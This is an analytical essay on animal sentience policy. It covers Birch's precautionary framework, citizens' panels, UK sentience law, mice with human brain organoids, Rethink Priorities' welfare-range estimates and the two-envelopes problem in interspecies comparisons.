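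- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system.
- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

An animal can be a sentience candidate without being probably sentient, but there must be positive evidence of sentience. Otherwise everything would be a candidate, because scientists can't conclusively rule out sentience in anything.

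Birch's other category, the investigation priority, is for animals that nobody has studied enough to classify as sentience candidates. Further research could plausibly make such an animal a candidate, and people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends that policymakers ask whether an animal is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient.

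| Category | Animals that Birch places in it |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | All adult vertebrates; adult octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; adult crabs, lobsters, crayfish and caridean shrimps; adult insects |
| Investigation priorities | Penaeid shrimps; insect larvae; spiders; snails and slugs; nematode worms |

Experts decide which category an animal belongs in. They disagree about which theory of consciousness is true, but Birch thinks they can agree about which theories are realistic possibilities, an agreement he calls a scientific meta-consensus. All the theories he includes give a crucial role to the forebrain, the midbrain, or something that does the same job in a different kind of brain. A crab could be sentient on some of these theories, so its brain and behaviour are worth examining, but a severed spinal cord or a single cell could not be sentient on any of them.

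Courts already rely on an agreement of this kind. Doctors may take organs from brain-dead donors, although a few people believe that any living tissue can feel. These people can still accept Birch's list as a fair account of what the present evidence supports.

### The proportionality tests and the citizens' panel

If an animal is a sentience candidate, people are obliged to discuss what precautions would be proportionate, but the animal isn't entitled to any particular protection. For example, if scientists found good evidence of sentience in dust mites, we might discuss precautions and decide that none were reasonable.

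Birch proposes four tests for these discussions:

- Permissibility in principle: the measure must not conflict too deeply with the public's shared values or violate absolute human rights, such as freedom from slavery.
- Adequacy: it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or by as much as any permissible measure can.
- Reasonable necessity: it must not impose costs beyond those reasonably needed to achieve this.
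- Consistency: people must be able to reconcile it with how they handle similar risks, or justify the difference.

The tests could lead to a ban on octopus farming. According to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, fewer than 10% of common octopus hatchlings in captivity survive to 60 days, most octopus species are solitary and become stressed when crowded, and nobody has established a humane way to slaughter farmed octopuses. Better tanks might therefore fail the adequacy test, and Birch thinks a ban would be proportionate. For lobsters, he thinks stunning before slaughter could be enough.

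He wants members of the public to apply the tests, because applying them means weighing things as different as an animal's pain and a farmer's income. If scientists or ethicists did this, their own values would decide the outcome without democratic scrutiny. He gives the example of Britain's scientific advisers, who recommended closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic and so implicitly judged that protecting hospitals mattered more than the harm to children.

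Birch therefore proposes a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. Over about six days, they would hear from experts, discuss each test in groups of 10 to 25 and then vote together. The panel could add members to speak for animals. Experts would estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk and say how confident they were, and the panel would decide how much risk was acceptable. Elected politicians could accept, amend or reject its advice.

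Birch opposes leaving policy to an expected value calculation because it can make a disputed moral choice look like a technical result. Somebody has to choose the numbers, such as how much a year of a dog's life counts compared with a year of a person's.

### Killing farmed shrimp without stunning

Suppose a farm kills a million penaeid shrimps a year by chilling them in ice. Equipment to stun them first would cost $5,000 a year, or half a cent per shrimp.

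If the law withholds protection until sentience is proved, a shrimp farmer needn't do anything. Penaeid shrimps met only one of the eight criteria in the 2021 review, mostly because there was little good evidence about them. The rule also gives the farmer no reason to pay for better evidence, which could only add to the farm's costs.

Under the expected value principle, whether to stun shrimps depends on the probability that they are sentient and on how bad death without stunning would be if they were. At a 10% chance of sentience, paying half a cent to stun each shrimp is worthwhile if sparing a definitely sentient shrimp this death is worth more than 5 cents. At a chance of one in a thousand, sparing it would have to be worth more than $5. These figures are invented and assume that stunning always works. If it worked half the time, both thresholds would double. People who agree about the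 evidence may still disagree about stunning because they disagree about how much a shrimp's pain counts.

Birch's answer depends on the kind of shrimp. Penaeid shrimps are investigation priorities, so he doesn't think the farm has to weigh up stunning yet. But he proposes requiring companies to get a licence to farm such animals where no welfare rules exist for them. To get one, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, help pay for the research behind it. Caridean shrimps are sentience candidates. If the farm raised them, a citizens' panel might find that stunning reduced the risk enough and that closing the farm would go further than necessary. Birch thinks a ban on slaughter methods that needlessly prolong or intensify suffering would be proportionate.

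The main difference between the two farms is how much scientists know, but Birch treats them very differently because without evidence we would be guessing at what helps. A shock that paralysed a shrimp without making it unconscious, for example, could make its death worse. But scientists can learn something about penaeid shrimps from their better-studied relatives, and testing whether a stunner works might not take long. The expected value principle does better here because it gives penaeid shrimps some weight now, although nobody knows what numbers to use in it.

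### Where concern would stop

Critics of precaution worry that a low threshold would extend moral concern without limit. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, accepts that caution would lead us to treat many beings as having at least some moral standing, and that our duties will grow as we affect more of them. He also takes seriously the possibility that plants and microbes matter morally. If moral weight adds up across individuals, then even a tiny chance that each one matters could, given their numbers, outweigh human interests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if microbes counted equally with people, it would seem monstrous to take antibiotics. Sebo thinks it is often permissible to neglect such risks, but they find his basis for this unclear.

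A cut-off at a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience would exclude microbes only if their chance were lower, which people could reasonably dispute. A firmer answer is that we can give a being some consideration without giving it equal consideration. But this doesn't help if we add up every small claim and there are enough beings.

Birch has a clearer stopping point, because he requires positive evidence. He imagines someone claiming that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays. We don't need a theory of consciousness to dismiss this, because the person has offered no evidence for it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that some scientists do interpret evidence about plants and bacteria as support for sentience. They ask why Birch dismisses this as speculation but takes midbrain theories seriously. Birch also excludes insect larvae because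 their central complex, the part of the insect brain he compares to our midbrain, isn't fully developed. On many theories, however, sentience depends on how the parts of a brain are connected, and no particular region is essential. Birch concedes that another panel of experts might reasonably have decided differently about insects.

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that nearly everyone accepts a duty not to take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but what this requires depends on which risks count as excessive. People can likewise dispute where Birch draws the line between realistic possibilities and speculation. Still, wrongly calling a borderline animal a sentience candidate would not burden people much, because the label only obliges them to discuss precautions.

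### Burdens on people

Precaution can also restrict people's freedom. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare two ways of being cautious about fishing. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, we should restrict fishing on suggestive evidence that fish feel pain. If we most want to avoid interfering with people who catch and eat fish, we should allow it until the evidence is strong. They see no reason why caution about harm should always come before caution about liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and they think he would have put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction.

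This is a strong objection to a rule banning anything that might hurt a possibly sentient animal. It is weaker against Birch, whose reasonable necessity test includes burdens on people, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think he might agree with them about liberty. Stunning shrimp is a small burden, but banning all fishing would take away people's livelihoods and food, so it would need a much stronger justification.

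Other critics think Birch protects animals too little, because citizens' panels consist of humans and will probably favour human interests and familiar habits. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose, for illustration, that insects have a 10% chance of being sentient and, if they are, are a millionth as sentient as a person. If a panel represented species by their numbers and expected sentience, it would have about a hundred members speaking for insects for each one speaking for people. They don't recommend such a panel, but they think Birch needs to explain why humans should have nearly all the seats.

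The legal scholar Adenitire argues that looking for common ground among very different moral views risks producing a "lowest-common-denominator standard of protection", especially since Birch includes views that deny animals moral status. Sebo also worries that any reasonable view that favours current practice could in effect veto reform.

Birch answers that a democratic society has to start from what its citizens can accept, and that citizens can decide to extend their concern to other animals. This justifies the procedure, but it doesn't show that the panel's decisions are morally right. A panel could follow the procedure and approve boiling lobsters alive, and the lobsters might still suffer terribly. People who think the lobsters suffer could keep campaigning, and Birch wants panels to revisit their decisions when significant new evidence appears.

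Panels have practical problems too. Whoever writes the list of options has a lot of influence over the result, so Birch would publish the list in advance and let interested groups add feasible proposals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that each policy and each kind of animal would need its own panel, and that most citizens would need long study to understand the science. Birch replies that citizens only have to judge values, while experts explain the risks in plain language. This helps with understanding, but the number of panels would remain a serious problem, so a government would probably have to reserve them for questions that affect very many animals.

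### Whether scientists decide too much

Birch's framework depends on keeping scientific judgements separate from moral ones. In *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, West (2026) argues that it fails to do this, because Birch wants the public to authorise the significant moral judgements in policy, but his framework requires scientists who are not accountable to the public to make some of them.

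Birch's definition of a sentience candidate supports West's criticism. It refers to a possibility of sentience that would be "irresponsible to ignore", and Birch says that applying it involves a value judgement. Two scientists might agree that there is a 5% chance that snails are sentient but disagree about whether 5% is too much to ignore, which is an ethical question. Yet if experts decide that snails are not candidates, no panel will discuss precautions for them.

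West proposes replacing the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, a structured way to collect expert opinions that makes the experts' value judgements clear and open to democratic oversight. For example, organisers might ask each scientist separately how likely it is that snails are sentient, and why, then publish all the answers. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, the public would see how much the experts disagreed. A citizens' panel could then decide how high the probability must be to justify precautions.

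This would be an improvement and seems compatible with the rest of Birch's framework. But the estimates would still depend heavily on how probable each scientist thought snail sentience was before looking at the evidence, and on which scientists the organisers invited. Birch is also wary of exact probabilities because experts have no agreed way to assign them. A published range would at least show these disagreements, which a single verdict that snails are not candidates would hide.

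### British law since 2022

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect the welfare of sentient animals. When the committee publishes a formal report, the responsible minister must respond to Parliament within three months (UK government, 2026). The Act therefore obliges ministers to consider animals, much as Birch wants decision-makers to consider sentience candidates, but it doesn't specify what they should do for animals.

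It covers all decapods, including penaeid shrimps, which Birch thinks need more investigation before they count as sentience candidates. It leaves out adult insects, which he considers candidates.

Many older laws define "animal" more narrowly. The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026), a letter dated 8 January, compares ten laws, including these:

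| Law | Fishes | Octopuses and squid | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | No | No | No |
| Zoo Licensing Act 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
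| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | In part | In part | In part |

A British researcher needs a licence to perform a painful procedure on an octopus but not on a crab, and nobody has to weigh the harm to the crab against the benefits or review the ethics of the experiment. People without veterinary training may diagnose illness in fish and implant tracking devices in them. The regulations on killing animals require people not to cause avoidable suffering to invertebrates, but no guidance explains which suffering is avoidable for a crab or an octopus.

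The committee calls these differences scientifically unjustifiable and recommends using the 2022 Act's definition throughout. This applies Birch's consistency test well, since nothing about crabs explains why the law should recognise their sentience but exclude them from the rules on painful research. However, the opinion (Meredith and Hawkins, 2026) may have little effect on its own. When the committee's chair sent it to a parliamentary committee in February, he noted that it was not a formal report and did not require a government response.

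On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to ministers, which Veit (2026) reproduces in full in *Breaking News*. The signatories support the committee's call for consistent definitions and ask for a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead the government to consider adding animals to the 2022 Act. Ministers can already add animals, but they have no standing process for deciding when to do so. The Animal Sentience Committee doesn't fill this gap, because its remit doesn't include defining sentience.

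The signatories are most concerned about insects, especially those farmed for food and animal feed, and cite the New York Declaration's claim that insect sentience is a realistic possibility. Farmers kill many of these insects as larvae, so a review would have to consider life stages as well as species. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 excludes larval forms, so if ministers extended it to insects without removing that exclusion, a farmer who killed only larvae would be unaffected.

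A standing process would give ministers a set occasion to look at the evidence, though reviewers might conclude that the evidence for insects was too weak to justify protection. Without such a process, an animal may have to wait until campaigners or a sympathetic minister take up its cause, and few people campaign for animals such as fly larvae. Birch's framework could supply part of the process, with experts classifying animals at fixed intervals and a panel considering precautions for those that became sentience candidates.

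### Mice with human brain tissue

Reviews of this kind assume that animals of the same species have much the same capacities. That may not be true of the mice in an experiment Kaganovsky and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2026. The researchers genetically modified the mice so that much of the cortex and hippocampus did not develop, which left them with about half the normal amount of brain tissue. Soon after the mice were born, the researchers put four human neural organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, into the empty space. The organoids grew and connected with the mice's nervous systems.

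*When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) describes tests on mice that lacked certain brain areas and had received human tissue. These mice moved broadly normally but differed from ordinary mice in coordination, working memory and spontaneous behaviour. Their spontaneous behaviour fell between that of ordinary mice and that of mice that lacked the same brain areas but had received no human tissue. Nothing so far suggests that the mice with human tissue gained human-like abilities.

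It is harder to tell whether the mice with human tissue suffer more or less than other mice. All three groups pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, but such responses can occur without pain. The mice with human tissue spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either other group, and reared up on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually treat both as possible signs of anxiety.

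Lavazza argues that a mouse's sentience may change as the tissue matures. The mouse might suffer more, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. It might also keep suffering but lose the usual ways of showing it, so researchers would underestimate the harm.

An adult mouse is a sentience candidate on Birch's account with or without the human tissue. Choosing precautions is the difficult part, because researchers rely on familiar signs of distress to decide when to give pain relief or end an experiment. Lavazza recommends repeated welfare checks and more cautious stopping criteria as the tissue matures. He also thinks reviewers should count the whole burden of the research, including the breeding of mice that never develop much of their cortex and hippocampus, and the culling of most littermates with an intact cortex, which reduced competition for resources.

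Under an ordinary stopping rule, researchers end an experiment when an animal shows severe distress. If a mouse could no longer show distress, that rule would never apply, however much the mouse was suffering. Farahany and Seth propose checks at intervals fixed in advance, and they want oversight committees to have the power to pause or stop a study if the usual signs of distress become less reliable.

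## How much weight an animal's interests should get

A committee that is sure a mouse suffers still has to decide how much that suffering counts against the treatments the research might produce. Comparing two kinds of animal raises the same difficulty. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* gives the example of deciding whether tail docking is worse for pigs than beak trimming is for chickens. People already make such judgments without noticing. Faria (2024), in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, points out that killing billions of animals a year for food implies a ranking of their welfare against ours.

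### Three quantities

How much an animal's pain should count depends on how likely the animal is to be sentient, how intense its experiences can be if it is, and whether an equally intense experience counts as much in that animal as in a human. Experiments can provide evidence about sentience and intensity, but whether equally intense experiences count equally is a moral question.

Suppose that there is a 40% chance that a crab is sentient, that its worst pain would be a tenth as intense as a person's, and that equally intense pains count equally. The crab's worst pain then counts 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.04 times as much as the person's. Someone who accepts the same estimates about crabs but thinks a crab's pain counts half as much as an equally intense human pain would get 0.02.

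Two animals' interests may get the same weight for different reasons. A small chance that a crab is in agony might count as much as the certainty that a rat is in mild discomfort. But a good experiment on sentience could multiply the weight given to the crab's interests several times or reduce it to almost nothing, while hardly changing the weight given to the rat's.

### Equal consideration and Kagan's hierarchy

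Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. The same treatment can harm some beings more than others. In his example, a slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, but a heavier blow that hurt the horse as much would be just as bad. Philosophers call this view unitarianism because it gives the same moral status to every being that has any. Humans may still count for more in practice, since they may feel some things more intensely or, as McMahan argues about death, have more to lose.

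In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that beings with more sophisticated minds have a higher moral status, and that the same amount of welfare matters more in a being of higher status. If a dog had a fifth of a person's status, for example, its headache would count a fifth as much as an equally painful human one.

One of Kagan's arguments that mice have a lower moral status than people appeals to fairness. Many people think we have stronger reasons to help those who are worse off. Even a good life for a mouse presumably contains far less welfare than an ordinary human life, so if mice and people have the same status, mice are among the worst off. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off should then help mice before nearly every human, including most people in poverty. Kagan finds this absurd. He thinks mice have no claim to as much welfare as people because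 their status is lower.

Singer can avoid this argument because, as a utilitarian, he aims to increase total welfare and gives no extra weight to the worse off. Other unitarians could judge how well off each being is by comparing how well it is doing with how well it could do. A thriving mouse would then count as better off than a starving person.

Kagan's hierarchical view is less convincing about pain. An adult has a much more sophisticated mind than a newborn baby, but hardly anyone thinks a burn matters less in the baby than an equally painful burn in the adult. Kagan could appeal to what the baby will become, but the burn seems bad because of how it feels now. On his view, if beings with far better minds than ours existed, their headaches might count for more than our equally painful ones. The view is more plausible about killing and fairness, where more than feeling matters.

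### Whether one species can be more conscious than another

It would be easier to compare animals if consciousness were a single quantity that humans had more of than hens, and hens more of than bees. Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argued against this picture in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020). They proposed five ways in which conscious animals can differ:

- Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives, and it can differ from one sense to another.
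- Evaluative richness is how varied and finely graded its good and bad feelings are.
- Unity is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view.
- Temporality is how far its experiences connect over time, from a continuous stream to memories of the past and plans for the future.
- Selfhood is how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

An octopus may see in rich detail but have a less unified mind than ours, because most of its neurons are in its arms, which can do a lot without the brain. A scrub-jay that stores nuts for the morning may score higher than the octopus on temporality and lower on some kinds of perception. To say which is more conscious overall, we would need to know how much unity should count against a given amount of visual detail, and we can't learn that from biology. Even perceptual richness can't be captured in a single number, since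 a dog's sense of smell is much richer than ours and its colour vision poorer.

The philosopher Andrew Lee thinks some animals could still be more conscious than others. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), he answers two common objections. One is that a creature is either conscious or it isn't, but a rod is also either bent or straight, and some bent rods are more bent than others. The other is that consciousness has several dimensions, but so does health, and a marathon runner is plainly healthier than someone with advanced heart disease. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is true, and that most theories imply it does. On integrated information theory, for instance, a creature with a higher Φ would be more conscious.

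Lee's argument and the five dimensions are compatible. If a human were ahead of a hen on every dimension, we could call the human more conscious without deciding how to weigh the dimensions against each other. If an octopus and a jay were each ahead on some dimensions, there might be no answer to which is more conscious. But being more conscious overall would not make an animal's pain worse. A person's detailed vision and sense of history don't obviously make a toothache worse, so only evaluative richness bears directly on pain.

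The other dimensions matter more when assessing what captivity takes away from an animal. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* proposes using all five to work out which parts of each kind of animal's experience captivity impoverishes. For example, a bare tank might deprive an octopus of visual variety without causing it pain.

### Rethink Priorities' method

The most systematic attempt to put numbers on these differences comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work many charitable funders use. Its Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered 11 farmed species. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* sets out four assumptions:

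- Utilitarianism: people ought to bring about as much expected welfare as they can.
- Hedonism: only experiences that feel good or bad affect welfare.
- Valence symmetry: equally intense good and bad experiences affect welfare equally, in opposite directions.
- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

Under these assumptions, a hen's moral weight is the amount of welfare she can have. Rethink Priorities compares animals to buckets and welfare to water, which is worth the same in any bucket, though some buckets hold more. An animal's capacity for welfare is its welfare range (the difference between its best and worst possible welfare at a time) multiplied by its lifespan. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and lives 10 years to the human's 80, its capacity is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80, or a sixteenth of the human's. Lifespan doesn't matter when comparing improvements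 over the same period, such as a year in a better barn.

Health economists measure benefits to people in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Averting one DALY gives someone the equivalent of an extra year in full health. To match this scale, the project defines the best human state as the average welfare of a person in full health, not the greatest joy anyone could feel.

Rethink Priorities uses invented numbers to show how a reform for hens can be converted into human terms. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. Hens in cages are half as badly off as they could be, at −2.5, and hens in a cage-free barn are a quarter as badly off, at −1.25. Moving a hen from a cage to a barn gains 1.25 units a year. A healthy human year is worth 50 units, so the move is worth 0.025 of a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) per hen, and moving 40 hens is worth one DALY. If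 a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1 instead, her range would be just as wide, but the same reform would be worth 0.045 of a DALY per hen. A welfare range therefore isn't enough to convert a reform into human terms. Someone also has to judge how well the animals are doing and where their lives stop being good for them.

### From traits to numbers

Nobody can measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so the project's researchers looked for indirect evidence. They started from three theories of what good and bad feelings are for. The feelings may reflect how good or bad something is for the animal, provide a common scale for making decisions, or help the animal learn. The researchers then listed more than 90 traits that might be connected with these functions, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, the ability to switch behaviour when a rule changes.

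Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* explains that specialists searched the literature for each trait in each species and gave one of five verdicts, from "likely no" (a 0–25% chance that the animals have the trait) to "likely yes" (above 75%). They often found no relevant studies, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, and recorded "unknown" in those cases. A consistency check showed that they had held pigs to a stricter standard than honeybees on one kind of reasoning, so they raised the pigs' verdict.

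The verdicts then went into a computer simulation, which Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes. Each of its 10,000 runs went through these steps:

1. For each trait, the program picked a probability from the range for its verdict and used it to decide at random whether the animal had the trait in that run. It treated every "unknown" as absent.
2. It added up the traits, giving those the researchers trusted most five times the weight of the others.
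3. It put the total through a formula and divided the result by the human one, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. It adjusted for the speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where people see a steady glow, and they may fit more experience into each second. The project gave this a 28% chance of mattering.
5. It multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

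The formula in step 3 greatly affects the result. Suppose a fish had six of a human's ten equally important traits. A formula that adds traits would give the fish 0.6 of a human's range. One that cubes the totals, on the idea that traits reinforce one another, would give it 0.6³, or about 0.22. Nobody knows which is right, so Duffy combined eight models with equal weight and then added a ninth that used only the number of neurons.

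### The estimates

The table gives the welfare range estimates from Fischer (2023), *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, as fractions of a human's range. In the simulations, 5% of values fell below the low figure and 5% above the high one. A zero means less than 0.0005. The average probabilities of sentience come from Duffy and the neuron counts from the project's neuron model, both as listed in Grilo (2025), *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*.

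| Animal | Probability of sentience | Low | Median | High | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 430 million |
| Chickens | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 220 million |
| Octopuses | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 500 million |
| Carp | 0.45 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 13 million |
| Bees | 0.47 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 900,000 |
| Salmon | 0.45 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 13 million |
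| Crayfish | 0.45 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 80,000 |
| Shrimp | 0.43 (borrowed from crabs) | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 80,000 |
| Crabs | 0.43 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 100,000 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.29 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 350,000 |
| Silkworms | 0.08 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 860,000 |

The figure for chickens is an estimate of how intense a chicken's best and worst feelings are compared with ours, scaled down for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It does not mean that one person is worth three chickens.

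Estimates for pigs run from 0.005 of a human's range to slightly more than a human's full range. The low figures come almost entirely from the neuron model. Without that model, the low figure for pigs rises to about 0.2, and the median barely changes. Duffy also warns that the spread covers only uncertainty within the method, not the chance that the whole approach is wrong.

Rethink Priorities itself finds it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, as its ranking implies. It let the result stand because the spreads of the two estimates overlap heavily, people may be biased towards vertebrates, and it had no principled way to change the scores.

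Fischer is more confident in rougher claims. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he thinks there is a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another, and a 60% chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. He thinks rejecting hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most theories of welfare.

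### What the figures already include

The published figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. The error is small for chickens, which are very probably sentient, but for black soldier flies it would reduce 0.013 to about 0.004. Someone who thinks these flies have a 10% chance of being sentient, instead of the 29% used in the published figure, can correctly scale that figure by 0.10 ÷ 0.29, which also gives roughly 0.004.

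Because of this multiplication, the published figure for shrimp, 0.031, is a compromise between two possibilities. Their welfare range is zero if they feel nothing, and probably well above 0.031 if they do feel. The figure is useful for maximising expected welfare, but it isn't an estimate of how much a shrimp can feel.

The project revised its numbers in a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is unchanged but the models are different. Brobin (2026) writes in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that the book combines three models: one gives every species the same range, one uses the number and density of neurons, and one adds up 48 behavioural traits. The project had left the equal-range model out of its earlier estimates, partly because critics could say it favoured animals.

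The book's average figures, which also include the probability of sentience, are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for octopuses and shrimp, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The shrimp figure is almost nine times the earlier median, but it should be compared with Duffy's average, which was already 0.19 because a few simulated values were very high. The book has no figure for silkworms or other larvae. Fischer has said that the team now stands behind only the book, and he advises using its numbers as rough orders of magnitude.

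Brobin objects that the traits are treated as yes-or-no, though many come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, but bonobos have far more complex social lives. In a reply below Brobin's article, Fischer agreed, but added that other errors have the opposite effect, since little-studied animals get no credit for traits that nobody has looked for. He called the models "toy models" that make sense only with some background assumptions. These include that humans and other animals probably don't differ much if only feelings matter, and that anyone who claims a large difference should have to justify it.

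Much of the result therefore depends on Fischer's starting assumption. Someone who assumed that a shrimp's feelings are a thousand times fainter than ours would find little in the traits to change their mind. Fischer has a reasonable case for his assumption, since pain evolved long before humans did and our special abilities mostly add variety to our feelings. But readers who don't share it have less reason to accept his numbers.

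### Counting neurons

Many people would rather weigh an animal's interests by its number of neurons, which scientists can at least count. A pig has about 1/200 as many neurons as a human, and a shrimp about a millionth as many. If the intensity of a feeling depends on how much brain activity it involves, animals with more neurons might have more intense feelings.

Many neurons have little to do with feeling, so a simple neuron count is a poor measure of how much an animal's pain matters. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that mainly helps to control movement. Weighting by neuron count would make an elephant's pain matter three times as much as a human's. Men also have on average about 16% more neurons in the neocortex than women, but people don't generally conclude that men's pain is 16%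 worse.

Counting only the neurons involved in pain would be better, but it is unclear whether having more of them would make pain more intense. Extra neurons might instead let an animal locate an injury more exactly or tell one kind of pain from another. Neurons also vary in size, firing rate and number of connections, so equal counts need not mean equal activity.

As a compromise, Grilo proposes multiplying the neuron fraction by Rethink Priorities' estimate and taking the square root. For chickens, this gives the square root of 0.00256 × 0.332, or about 0.03. For shrimp, it gives 0.00017, about 1/180 of Rethink Priorities' median. Grilo wants brain size to limit what a list of behaviours can imply, which is sensible for animals that score well by doing simple versions of many things. But there is no independent reason to think the right answer lies halfway between the two methods.

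### Whether the traits measure intensity

*The acuity problem* raises a more basic objection: evidence about traits tells us how many levels of feeling an animal has, but its welfare range depends on how intense its best and worst feelings can be. The paper describes an imaginary man, Loïc, who can feel slight discomfort and unbearable agony but nothing in between, so he has few levels of feeling but a very wide range. An animal could also have thousands of levels and never feel anything worse than a pinprick.

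Rethink Priorities expects animals that face more complex choices to have more intense feelings, because they need to rank more problems by urgency. For example, an ant might have only two levels of bad feeling, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level 1 and starvation at level 2. It may then risk drowning to get a leaf when it is only slightly hungry. Evolution could fix this by adding a level between levels 1 and 2, so that the fear of drowning feels worse than mild hunger but less bad than starvation. It could also add a level 3 for starvation and move the fear of drowning up to level 2. Either change would make the ant choose better, but only the second would let it suffer more intensely.

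There are some reasons to expect range and complexity to go together. Unnecessarily intense pain might distract an animal from other dangers, and very intense feelings might use more energy. But an animal that is about to starve perhaps should ignore everything else, and nobody knows whether intense pain uses more of a brain's energy than mild pain does. Rethink Priorities' earlier report, *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, also found that some kinds of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range and others with a narrower one.

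This objection seems right, but it doesn't support the view that simple animals feel little. If an animal's traits tell us hardly anything about how intensely it feels, a shrimp's worst pain could be as bad as ours or far milder, and the fact that a shrimp has few of those traits is no reason to prefer the milder estimate.

More behavioural data may not help researchers compare welfare across species. Browning argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that the data cannot separate differences in welfare from differences in how the signs of welfare relate to it. Suppose the same rough handling triples a sheep's stress hormones but only doubles a pig's. The sheep may be suffering more, or sheep may release more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering. Researchers would have to assume that the two species are alike in one of these respects before they could compare them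 in the other.

### The two-envelopes problem

Even someone who has settled on how likely each possibility is may not know how to average them. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a chicken's pain counts 1/100 as much as a similar human pain and an even chance that it counts the same. If you set the human's pain at 1, the chicken's averages (0.01 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.505. Sparing two chickens this pain would then be slightly better than sparing one person.

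You could just as well set the chicken's pain at 1. The human's is then worth either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. A chicken's pain is therefore worth 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02 of a human's, so you would have to spare 51 chickens to do more good than by sparing one person. If you had to choose between sparing one person and sparing ten chickens, the two calculations would lead to opposite choices, although your beliefs about chickens were the same in both.

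The name comes from an old puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You hold one. The other seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, an average of 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as the same sum in both cases, when it is larger if the other envelope contains less. In the chicken example, setting human pain at 1 assumes that human pain is worth the same whichever theory is true, and setting chicken pain at 1 assumes this of chicken pain. Both assumptions cannot hold if the ratio between the two differs from theory to theory.

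Michael St. Jules argues for using human pain as the fixed unit, because we know from our own experience how bad it is. We are unsure about the chicken's pain, just as someone holding a kilogram weight might be unsure how heavy a stone is. On this approach, a chicken counts 0.505 times as much as a human. But a chicken that could reason in the same way would use its own pain as the unit and conclude that a human counts 50.5 times as much as a chicken. It would be strange for the two to disagree if there were a single correct ratio.

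We could also use a scale that fixes the value of neither pain. Suppose the human's pain is worth 10 and the chicken's 0.1 on the first theory, and both are worth 1 on the second. The human's pain then averages 5.5 and the chicken's 0.55, so the chicken's pain counts 0.1 times as much as the human's. We can get any answer between 0.02 and 0.505 by choosing a suitable scale, so we would need a reason to choose one scale over another.

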